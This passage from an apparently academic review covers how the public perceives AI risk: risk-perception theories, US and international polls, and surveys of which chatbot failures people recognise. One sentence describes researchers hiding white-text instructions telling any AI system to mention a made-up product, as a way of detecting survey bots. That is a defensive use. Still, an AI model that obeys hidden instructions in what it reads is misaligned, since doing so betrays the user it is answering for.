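The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who pressed this objection hardest, argued that the two dimensions explain individual judgments much less well than average ones. He also argued that people may dread something because they judge it risky, rather than the reverse. According to *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), he found in his work on hazards such as nuclear waste that attitudes and moral values influence perceived risk more than cognitive factors do. For example, someone may object on moral grounds to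 a machine deciding who goes to prison, even if the machine is familiar and well tested.

Averages can still explain why a population considers nuclear power riskier than X-rays, which matters to a regulator, even if they explain badly why two neighbours disagree. Researchers have also run psychometric studies on individuals, and they could add moral qualities to the list. The objection about cause and effect is harder to answer, because people give all their ratings in one sitting and factor analysis cannot establish which judgement came first.

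The dimensions also change between studies. In 1978, the "dreaded" rating had slightly more weight in the dimension later called unfamiliarity (0.67) than in the one later called dread (0.60). By 2013, it clearly belonged to dread. The labels are interpretations of a statistical pattern, and another list of hazards could produce a different pattern.

### Ratings of robots and AI

Researchers who borrow the method for AI often change it in ways that affect what they can find. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) showed 340 online participants one of four videos of robots with people. In one video, a four-legged robot rounds a corner and walks towards an oncoming person. Participants imagined themselves in the video and answered 22 questions. Factor analysis of the answers gave four dimensions of perceived danger: emotional states such as nervousness, physical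 vulnerability, ominousness, and cognitive readiness (how alert and cautious a person would be).

These four dimensions accounted for 84% of the variance, but they correlated so strongly with one another (0.59 to 0.81) that Molan and colleagues added a general factor of perceived danger. That structure also fit best in a second sample of 159 people, who watched new videos and answered a shortened list of 12 questions.

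This result doesn't show that dread and unfamiliarity are absent. None of the questions asked whether a robot was new or poorly understood, so a dimension of unfamiliarity was unlikely to emerge. The original map also compares many hazards, while this scale measures reactions to one robot at a time. People's reactions to a robot that flips a person upside down in a chair are weak evidence of how they judge software that screens benefit claims. Brauner and colleagues cover a much broader range of AI, with 71 scenarios, but they asked about likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value rather than the nine qualities. A direct test would have one group of people rate many AI uses on the original scales, alongside familiar hazards such as cars.

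### Small accidents as signals

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released so little radioactivity that probably nobody will die from it. Yet it led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and reduced operation of reactors around the world. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes a framework to explain how an event with little physical harm can have such large consequences.

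The social amplification of risk framework takes the idea of amplification from communications theory. News of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends. Each selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a changed version. Heavy coverage, open disagreement among experts, dramatic reporting and powerful symbols can increase concern. People then respond, for instance by protesting or avoiding a product, and others react to those responses.

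The effects can spread to companies that had no part in the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, then fell by more than a quarter. Amplification can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although those are the riskiest phases of operation. Social processes can also reduce concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues cite the public's low interest in indoor radon and in driving without seat belts.

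A small accident can cause wide alarm because of what people infer from it. A train wreck may kill many people yet cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A minor accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can lead people to think that nobody understands or controls the technology, and that worse will follow. People can also draw troubling conclusions from reassurance. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that when regulators describe a contaminant as a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators do not care about those it will harm.

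For AI, this implies that a minor failure by an unfamiliar system may cause more concern than a deadlier accident with a familiar machine, and that the concern will spread to other companies' products. The Cruise accident seems to fit, since one pedestrian's injury had consequences well beyond the accident itself. But almost any reaction can be described afterwards as amplification or attenuation, and Kasperson and colleagues call their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" rather than a finished theory. They also reject the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, which is hard to reconcile with their metaphor, because measuring amplification requires an original signal for comparison.

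Researchers could test the framework fairly by rating AI incidents in advance for how unfamiliar and uncontrollable the systems seem, then tracking media coverage and public reaction. If the number of people hurt predicted the reaction better than those ratings did, or if concern did not spread beyond the company responsible, the results would count against the framework.

### Worldviews

Cultural theory explains judgments of risk by people's values rather than by features of the hazard. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear what threatens the kind of society they prefer. Under this theory, egalitarians should worry about AI that concentrates wealth and power in a few companies, while individualists should worry less about that and more about rules that restrict what people may build.

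Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for such patterns in a representative survey of 5,255 American adults. They sorted respondents by their answers to nine questions about AI and found four groups:

| Group | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% |

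The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence for cultural theory, because it suggests that one worldview shapes judgements of both risks.

The study offers only limited support for cultural theory because its predictors included political ideology and party but no direct measure of cultural worldview. An anxious person would report worry about both AI and speeding, as would a respondent who habitually picks the strongest answer. Cultural theory also predicts that different people will fear different things, whereas the groups in the study differ mostly in how alarmed they are in general. The theory would gain support if egalitarians and individualists ranked the same AI risks in different orders, and lose support if measures of worldview did not improve predictions after researchers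 accounted for general anxiety and politics.

### Trust in those in charge

Most people cannot inspect a reactor or a language model, so they may judge the people who run it instead. Kasperson and colleagues observe that the wider consequences of an accident often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether people think institutions can control the risk and are managing it fairly. In their example, officials resign on grounds of conscience, which may lead people to suspect that managers are hiding something.

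Trust in an institution differs from trust in a system, and AI studies often measure trust in the system. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), for instance, sets out the hypothesis that one form of trust in an AI investment adviser makes its recommendations seem less risky. Both kinds of trust probably matter. Brauner and colleagues describe earlier research in which people generally trusted AI in personal lifestyle applications but were more sceptical of its use by companies and governments. In Rafe and colleagues' survey, people's comparisons of AI with human drivers were related to trust rather than to the general level of concern about AI.

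The theory predicts that people will see the same AI system as riskier when an organisation they distrust runs it, and that evidence of concealment will raise perceived risk even if the accident rate has not changed. A correlation between distrust and perceived risk can't settle this, because people who dislike AI may distrust its makers for that reason, as the affect heuristic would suggest. An experiment could describe the same benefits algorithm to everyone and vary only the agency that runs it. If people saw the same risk whether or not they trusted the agency, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

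## Opinion polls on AI risk

Pollsters tend to ask a few general questions about AI rather than have people rate it for dread or unfamiliarity, as psychometric researchers would. They often repeat the same questions each year, and the answers give a fair record of the public mood. But a change of wording can move a result by 20 percentage points or more, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the exact wording of the question.

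### Where American opinion stands

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of American adults, all with probability samples. One pollster called random telephone numbers, and the other four used online panels recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out polls of volunteers, which can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

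The table below lists the five surveys and a sixth by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which also used a random panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the sixth survey's results.

| Poll, 2026 | Adults surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives; 34% expect more good |
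| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer when they could also choose a middle one |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More people are negative than positive |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited; 9% are more excited; 37% are equally both |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% think AI is developing too fast; 8% think it is too slow |
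| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society; 2% call it "extremely good" |

Pew has the longest record. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) give the results for every year since 2021 in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. In 2021, 37% were mainly concerned and 18% mainly excited, a ratio of about two to one. The ratio is now nearly six to one.

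Almost all of the rise in concern since 2021 came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans who were concerned went from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. Pew changed its question after 2021. The first version began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may have sounded duller and less threatening than "AI".

### How wording changes the results

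A middle option seems to draw people mostly away from the positive answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, and 34% expected more good than harm. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) reported in March that 34% of registered voters in an NBC News poll thought the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. Both figures are almost four times Pew's 9%. The negative shares, 55% and 57%, are close to Pew's 52%. Many people who feel "equally concerned and excited" may therefore lean towards the positive side when they have to choose. The comparison is rough because Pew asks about feelings, while the other two ask about effects.

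Results also depend on the subject of the question. AP-NORC's 64% is the largest negative figure in the table, but it measures opinions about the pace of AI development. Someone who happily uses a chatbot every day can still think companies are moving too fast.

People also report different worries depending on whether pollsters give them a list. In 2021, job loss was among the top reasons for concern that people gave Pew. In August 2024, Pew instead asked people to rate six worries: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job loss. The list did not include human survival. Rafe and colleagues later analysed the answers and divided respondents into four groups. In the most worried group, about 94% were "extremely concerned" about impersonation and about misuse of personal information, while job loss came last at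 74%. These figures cover only one group, and opinion may have changed between the surveys, but people may think of jobs first and then rate other dangers higher once someone mentions them.

### What it means to be "concerned" about human survival

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% in the headline combines the first two groups.

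Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a reasonable reading, but anyone who puts the chance above zero could agree, and the words "could potentially" make agreeing even easier.

To find out how likely people think human extinction is, pollsters have to ask for a number, because asking how concerned people are doesn't measure this. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because the loss would be total, while someone who puts it at 20% may not be concerned, perhaps because they think nothing can be done about it.

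When Quinnipiac asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. This hints that most of the 73% did not think extinction likely, since more of them would probably have chosen a halt if they had. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

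The 73% also can't show that survival is people's chief worry, because Quinnipiac asked about it on its own, and the same person can be very concerned about extinction, fraud and losing a job. When Quinnipiac made people choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

Other polls suggest that people worry at least as much about jobs. McClain and Park found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more jobs. In *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune about the AP-NORC poll, a Minnesota truck driver said his main concern was job loss, including losing his own job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but said he could do nothing to control how AI develops.

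AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and roughly half said it about promoting innovation. The near-tie between human control and protecting workers is hard to interpret because people could give every goal the highest rating. "Human control" is also a broad phrase that covers both preventing a rogue superintelligence and having an official check a decision about someone's benefits.

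These results suggest that Americans worry more about jobs and about what other people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. The evidence is indirect because respondents did not rank human survival against job loss in any of these questions.

### The United States and other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries how concerned or excited they were about AI. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that a median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. In the United States half were mainly concerned, a figure matched only by Italy, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The share mainly concerned was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

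Two surveys of 37 countries, published within a week of each other in September 2026, seem at first to disagree. Pew found that more people expect AI to cause job loss than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The United States was the third most pessimistic country on that question (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*). Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighs concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings than negative ones.

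Differences in the questions probably explain most of this contrast, since a person can feel hopeful about AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. The choice of countries may explain some of it. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup similarly found high levels of worry in Western ones.

Low trust in government may partly explain why Americans stand out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. This fits the theory that people judge a technology partly by the institutions in charge of it, although comparing countries can't separate the effect of trust from that of other differences between them.

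National averages also hide how much opinion varies with what AI is used for. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from 29 countries to a 2024 survey. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing surgery on them. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robot surgery. Concern was highest on all three questions in the Philippines, which is not a rich country.

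Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in these answers. The rest came from differences between people in the same country, so two Americans chosen at random may well disagree more than the average American and the average Korean do.

### Party, age, gender and use of AI

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, a recent reversal. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats who were mainly concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The share of Republicans fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned.

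The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. It is seven points on Pew's question, but AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an even larger gap from an online panel, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". Some people who answer "too fast" may partly be giving their opinion of President Trump, a Republican who has opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. The parties differ much less over whether the government should protect workers and keep AI under human control.

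Age used to be a simple matter, because older people worried more. McClain and Park's figures show how far that has changed:

| Age | Mainly concerned, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% |

The national figure has been steady since 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Fear for jobs may help explain the rise among young adults, since the share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. It can't fully explain the changes in concern, because that expectation also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, who became less concerned overall.

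Women tend to be more worried about AI than men. According to Axios, Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries found this pattern, as well as more concern among people with less education and more enthusiasm among heavy internet users. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, review possible reasons for the gender gap, including women's lower participation in the companies that build AI and their greater worry about personal security. They find no consistent link between income and concern about AI in earlier surveys.

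Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that experience with a tool such as ChatGPT was related to people's concerns about AI. Their sample matched the census on several characteristics but was not a probability sample. Most of the earlier research they cite found that people who know more about AI or use it more view it more favourably. In one study, for instance, people with more experience of AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and surgery, but not of autonomous weapons.

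Trying AI may not make people worry less about it. Where users are less worried than non-users, the reason could be that people who dislike AI have less reason to try it. Most Americans under 30 say they use chatbots, yet their concern has risen faster than any other age group's. They are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as to say that chatbots help it.

### Four risk profiles and their views on driving

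Rafe and colleagues found their four groups through a latent class analysis of Pew's August 2024 data. This method assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, and that everyone in a group has the same probability of giving a particular answer. Within a group, the answers to different questions should be independent. The probability of any set of answers is then

P(answers) = Σₖ [share of group *k* × Πⱼ P(answer to question *j* | group *k*)].

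For example, the Extreme Alarm group makes up 29.1% of adults. Its members have a 0.944 probability of being "extremely concerned" about impersonation and a 0.738 probability of being "extremely concerned" about job loss. The model therefore predicts that about 20% of all adults (0.291 × 0.944 × 0.738) belong to this group and give both answers. A computer adjusts the shares and probabilities until the predictions fit the real answers as closely as possible.

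The nine questions covered the six worries, the balance of concern and excitement, trust in AI to make important decisions, and regulation. Rafe and colleagues tried models with one to seven groups, and choosing among them was partly a matter of judgement. The fit kept improving up to seven, but they chose four because the gains were shrinking and a five-group model would have had one group with only 1.5% of the sample.

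The table below shows the groups' answers, including those to two of the nine driving questions, which were not used to form the groups. For phone use while driving, 1 is the most serious rating and 3 is the least serious. For the comparison of AI and human drivers, 1 means AI is much better and 4 means humans are much better.

| Group | Usual answer on the six worries | Trust in AI for important decisions | Phone use at the wheel | AI or human drivers |
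|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | Extremely concerned | 79% distrust it | 1.19 | 2.42 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | Very concerned | 68% distrust it | 1.20 | 2.47 |
| Moderate Skeptics | Somewhat concerned | 46% distrust it | 1.39 | 2.64 |
| AI Ambivalent | No usual answer | 38% trust it | 1.45 | 2.32 |

"AI Ambivalent" is a slightly misleading name for the most positive group, in which 44% are more excited than concerned.

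Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind, but three of the four groups each consist largely of people who favour the same point on a five-point scale. The assumption of independence also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, including pairs among the six questions about worries, which all use that scale. People's habits in filling in rating scales may therefore explain some of the grouping.

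The link between worry about AI and worry about driving hazards is modest. The two more worried groups differ from the other two by about a quarter of a point or less on a three-point scale of worry about driving hazards. They barely differ from each other on that scale, although one is far more alarmed about AI.

More surprisingly, all four groups average close to the midpoint of 2.5 when comparing AI with human drivers, and the most alarmed group is slightly more favourable to AI drivers than the Moderate Skeptics are. Rafe and colleagues offer trust as the explanation, but it fits only the AI Ambivalent, who trust AI most and rate its driving highest. Among the other three groups, the more a group distrusts AI for important decisions, the better it rates AI drivers. Rafe and colleagues say that the Moderate Skeptics have the second-highest distrust of AI, but by their own figures both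 of the more worried groups distrust it more. Perhaps people who are alarmed about everything on the road also think poorly of human drivers.

Demographic characteristics only weakly predict which group a person belongs to. The strongest result is for gender. Men had about twice women's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, but their odds of being in Extreme Alarm did not differ clearly from women's. The odds of being AI Ambivalent fell by about 5% with each step up a nine-step income scale, so they were about a third lower for the richest than for the poorest. Income had no clear relation to Extreme Alarm. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be in Extreme Alarm in these data, which predate the reversal between the parties.

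### What polls leave out

People can support a policy in a poll without giving anything up. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Respondents would not expect to notice slower development, however. Support might be lower if the question included a specific drawback, such as a two-year wait for a new cancer drug.

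Many respondents know little about the AI systems they are asked about. Palm and colleagues cite surveys in which most Americans had heard of AI but were unfamiliar with many of its applications. They also cite a review of 14 national polls, which casts doubt on whether the public has any shared understanding of the term, so one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a weapon. They gave their own respondents a definition, "the ability of computers to learn and act like humans", which makes answers easier to compare but may itself make AI seem uncanny.

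Attitudes towards AI in general are a poor guide to what people do with a particular product. Some young adults, for example, worry about chatbots but still use them. This matters less for policy, because a voter who wants stricter rules can act on that opinion without ever having used AI, and politicians have reason to pay attention to it. But a general poll cannot predict whether the same voter would accept an AI diagnosis or get into a driverless taxi. Bautista and colleagues' question about driverless cars is a better guide because it is more specific, but in 2024 few respondents could have ridden in one.

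## Which kinds of AI failure the public recognises

Polls measure how worried people are about AI, but not whether they know how it fails, for example that chatbots invent court cases. Li and colleagues tested this knowledge in their 2026 survey by comparing the failures people thought possible with the failure modes from their earlier incident study.

### How the survey worked

In August 2025 the researchers recruited 960 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants imagined using a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that their opinions of ChatGPT would not affect their answers. The study used 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 failure modes, and many came from real incidents.

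Each participant saw one scenario. Half read only about how someone used Waso, such as asking it for legal advice about a property line. They described something that could go wrong and a possible consequence, and rated how likely each was. The other half also read about the failure, in this case Waso citing a local law that does not exist. They rated how likely such a failure was, then described a consequence.

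Eight experts in responsible AI, seven of them still students, checked the scenarios. Four experts saw each scenario, chose the failure modes that fitted it, and then said whether the researchers' choice was plausible. At least three of the four agreed on 21 scenarios. The research team discussed the other three, moved two to a different failure mode and left the third unchanged.

### What people named

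Among participants who saw only the use, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described hallucination. About 480 people answered this question, so sampling error is only around four percentage points. But "poor output" is a broad category that includes gibberish and flattery, as well as remarks as vague as "AI can make mistakes", which are weak evidence that someone recognises a particular failure.

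Participants seldom mentioned malicious use, developers' collection and use of data, or companies' failure to explain what a system cannot do. Data collection and poor disclosure are upstream failures, which arise in design, training or release. Li and colleagues conclude that people mostly notice failures they can see in a chatbot's answers.

When participants explained their general opinion of AI's capabilities, before seeing a scenario, many had no failures in mind. More than half of these explanations (54.8%) were entirely positive, and 15.3% mentioned hallucination. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based".

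People judged most of the failures they read about to be likely, especially failures in use. Everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their essays called that very likely, while only one person said the same of a summary that turned into gibberish. Participants rated physical harms as less likely than other harms, which matches the incident records. Some may also have assumed that users would be careful. One participant who read the nut-allergy scenario had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for an allergic guest, because "It could be life and death."

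An open question about who should address the harms produced these answers:

| Who should act | Share of participants who named them |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

Almost three in ten (29.5%) wanted several of these groups to share the work. The low figure for users means that few people thought of them, but it doesn't show that the rest excused them. A participant might well have said yes if asked directly whether a lawyer should check a chatbot's citations.

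### Do perceived risks follow the setting?

Li and colleagues argue that people connect risks with the setting more than with the failure mode. Their main example is a pair of scenarios, one about a trivia night and one about cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, which they class as the same failure of commonsense reasoning. People who read that Waso had overlooked Kenya in the trivia scenario worried most often about false beliefs and a loss of trust. Of the roughly 20 who read about the recipe, 17 named bodily injury. People who saw only the cooking request, without the recipe, foresaw much the same dangers.

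The contrast is convincing, but it is less certain that both scenarios have the same failure mode. The trivia night was the disputed scenario, which the research team kept after at least two of its four experts declined to endorse its failure-mode label. Anyone who considers the Kenya answer a hallucination would say that the two scenarios differ in failure mode as well as setting.

The pattern also has exceptions in the survey's own counts. The table compares the legal-advice scenario with the three scenarios about data collection. Each count comes from a group of 18 to 21 people.

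| Request to Waso | Failure | Most common risk, use only | Most common risk, use and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice on a property line | Cites a law that does not exist | Legal trouble (14) | Legal trouble (17) |
| Research on a current event | Reproduces long passages from a paywalled article | Trouble at college (11) | Financial loss (8) |
| Addresses of places to visit | Gives a real person's name, email address and phone number | Lost productivity (8) | Disclosure of personal data (10) |
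| Ideas for a long weekend | Uses a personal detail the user had not mentioned recently | Lost productivity (18) | No notice of, or control over, how data is used (7) |

In the legal-advice scenario, people foresaw the same harm with or without a description of the failure. In all three data-collection scenarios, the description changed the most common answer, and in two of them a privacy harm replaced lost productivity. People therefore seem to think of obvious mistakes from the setting alone, but not of problems with data. Many can still work out why a data leak matters once they learn it has happened.

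### How the sample and scenarios could bias the results

The sample probably exaggerates the gap between visible and upstream failures because it includes unusually many AI users. Ninety-three per cent of participants used generative AI, and about 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey published that June. Regular users see bad answers for themselves, so they have more reason to mention them. Non-users named data collection more often, and one said that generative AI "is built on the theft of intellectual properties". But there were only 63 non-users, and they had chosen to take a survey advertised as being about AI, so committed objectors may be more common among them than among American non-users generally.

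Online panels also tend to attract people who know more than average about technology, so the wider public may be less aware of hallucination than this sample was. Some panel members let a chatbot answer for them. To detect this, the researchers added an instruction in tiny white text to each open question, telling any AI system to mention a made-up product called Nexis.

Several scenarios fitted more than one failure mode. In one, a "robot lawyer" drafts a letter that cites invented precedents. Li and colleagues use it to represent poor disclosure of a system's limits, but most of their experts also chose hallucination. A participant who predicted the invented precedents would have recognised the failure, but their answer would have counted towards hallucination, and poor disclosure would have appeared overlooked.

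Most scenarios also made the participant the user, and few people imagine themselves using AI to harm others. This probably explains why malicious use came up so rarely, even though impersonation ranks high when pollsters ask people to rate their worries about AI.

The wording of the main question matters more than any of these problems. The question was what could go wrong "in a scenario like this", and someone planning a trivia night has little reason to mention the books a company used to train its model. The survey therefore measures what comes to mind in a particular situation, which may be much less than people know. It also can't show whether people recognise the failures of AI agents, because Waso only produces text and images and cannot buy groceries or delete a database.

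### Other ways of measuring recognition

For *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (2025), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 123 Americans in December 2024 to rate how likely a chatbot was to produce each of 13 listed kinds of harmful output, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). Factor analysis sorted 12 of these into three groups, with median ratings of 1.5 for offensive language, 2 for discrimination, and 3 for misinformation and unhelpful answers.

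Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people consider most of these risks unlikely, while Li and colleagues found the opposite and suggest that scenarios make risks easier to relate to. The studies' choice of failures may matter just as much to this difference, because a chatbot that incites violence is more extreme than one that gets a fact wrong. Half of Li and colleagues' participants also rated failures they had just thought of themselves, and people rarely volunteer something they consider far-fetched.

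Both studies found that false or unhelpful answers are the failures people most expect. Tolsdorf and colleagues deliberately left out risks that users can't observe in a chatbot's output, so their results don't cover upstream failures. They also found that frequent users saw less risk, which is another reason to be careful with a sample made up almost entirely of users.

Even when people look for failures, they seem to find mainly the obvious ones. *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), by much the same team, asked 254 Americans to check a chatbot for problematic or unfair responses. Participants often tested whether it showed political favouritism or would give instructions for illegal acts, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*. Tolsdorf says ordinary users lack good strategies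 for probing a model, especially for subtler harms such as implicit bias.

*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared concern about named risks with ratings of concrete applications. The 139 participants were nearly all students, mostly in computing, at or around one American university. They first rated their concern about 12 risks, such as "privacy/data security", on a five-point scale. They then rated how risky ten applications were and how willing they would be to adopt them, without being told which risk each application was meant to represent.

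| Named risk | Concern | Matching application | Perceived risk | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3.98 | Smart-home assistant | 3.14 | 3.44 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | Drones that respond to threats | 3.45 | 2.95 |
| Job displacement | 3.69 | Factory automation | 2.82 | 3.55 |
| Psychological effects | 3.63 | Assistant that manages tasks | 2.38 | 3.83 |
| Social inequality | 3.55 | Personalised learning platform | 2.43 | 3.86 |
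| Bias | 3.37 | Job-matching platform | 3.10 | 3.31 |

The average was 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the applications. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that students know about risks in the abstract but fail to spot them in practice. That conclusion goes too far, because a student could reasonably be very worried about privacy across every company that holds their data and only moderately worried about a single product such as a smart-home assistant. The matching of risks to applications is also loose, since public surveillance represents "ethical implications" in the study's design and "misuse" in its results.

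The link between perceived risk and willingness to adopt is clearer. Across the ten applications, the correlation between their averages is −0.96, although, as in the psychometric studies, averages overstate the link for any one person. Computing students were more concerned about the named risks than students in other fields, but also more willing to adopt the applications.

Concrete cases lowered the ratings in this study, while scenarios drew out many risks in Li and colleagues' survey. These results need not conflict, because Li and colleagues either described a failure or asked for one, whereas the students read about products that were working normally.

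### Why people may miss upstream failures

People may not mention upstream failures because they cannot see them, seldom hear about them, or don't think the failures matter much.

People thought of hallucination far more often than data collection. A lack of reports does not explain this well, because data collection appeared more often than hallucination in Li and colleagues' earlier incident study. A lack of reports better explains why people seldom thought of poor disclosure, which hardly appeared in that study. Incident counts are only a rough guide to what people hear about, because a database can record a story once even if millions of people read it.

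People can also miss problems with how AI systems use data. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom about chatbots and found that many did not know how their data was used. Even seeing the data may not be enough to reveal a problem. In the experiment behind *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), participants looked at images for training a system to recognise emotions. According to Penn State, every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black, but most participants did not notice the bias. They relied on the system's performance to judge whether it was biased. Black participants were more likely to see a problem when all the unhappy faces were Black.

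Some people care about how an AI system's training data was collected and labelled once they know about it. *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people in which signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who had labelled it, led participants to expect fairer results. Those who expected fairer results also trusted the system more. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans. "Thief" was one of the 20 main types, and people who chose it tended to trust AI less and be less willing to use it. A few may have meant that AI steals jobs rather than data. Still, if people who object to how companies gather data also avoid AI, a survey of users will underestimate how common that objection is.

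Users can't see a data centre's water use in a chatbot's answer, and the resources AI consumes hardly appeared in the incident study. Yet 11.6% of Li and colleagues' participants mentioned the environment when explaining their opinion of AI's impact. Li and colleagues suggest that media coverage has raised awareness, but they don't mention that their question asked about AI's impact on "you, people around you, society, and the environment". The word "environment" may have reminded participants of something they already knew, and a mention of training data might have done the same for that topic.

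### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would start by separating what people recall from what they recognise. Participants would answer an open question, then see a list of failures that includes some invented ones to detect guessing. For each failure, they would say whether they had heard of it, how often they think it happens and how serious they think it is. This would distinguish people who have never heard of a failure, such as indiscriminate data collection, from those who have heard of it but consider it trivial.

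An experiment could then test what changes the answers. One group would use a chatbot that shows where its training material came from and whether the owners agreed to its use. Another would use the ordinary version and read several news stories about data collection, and a third would do neither. A few weeks later, everyone would answer the open question again. If only the labelled chatbot made people more likely to name data collection, the main obstacle would be its lack of visibility. If the news stories also had this effect, people may not have heard enough about it. If both groups remembered the information but rated data collection low for seriousness and still didn't name it, they probably consider it unimportant.

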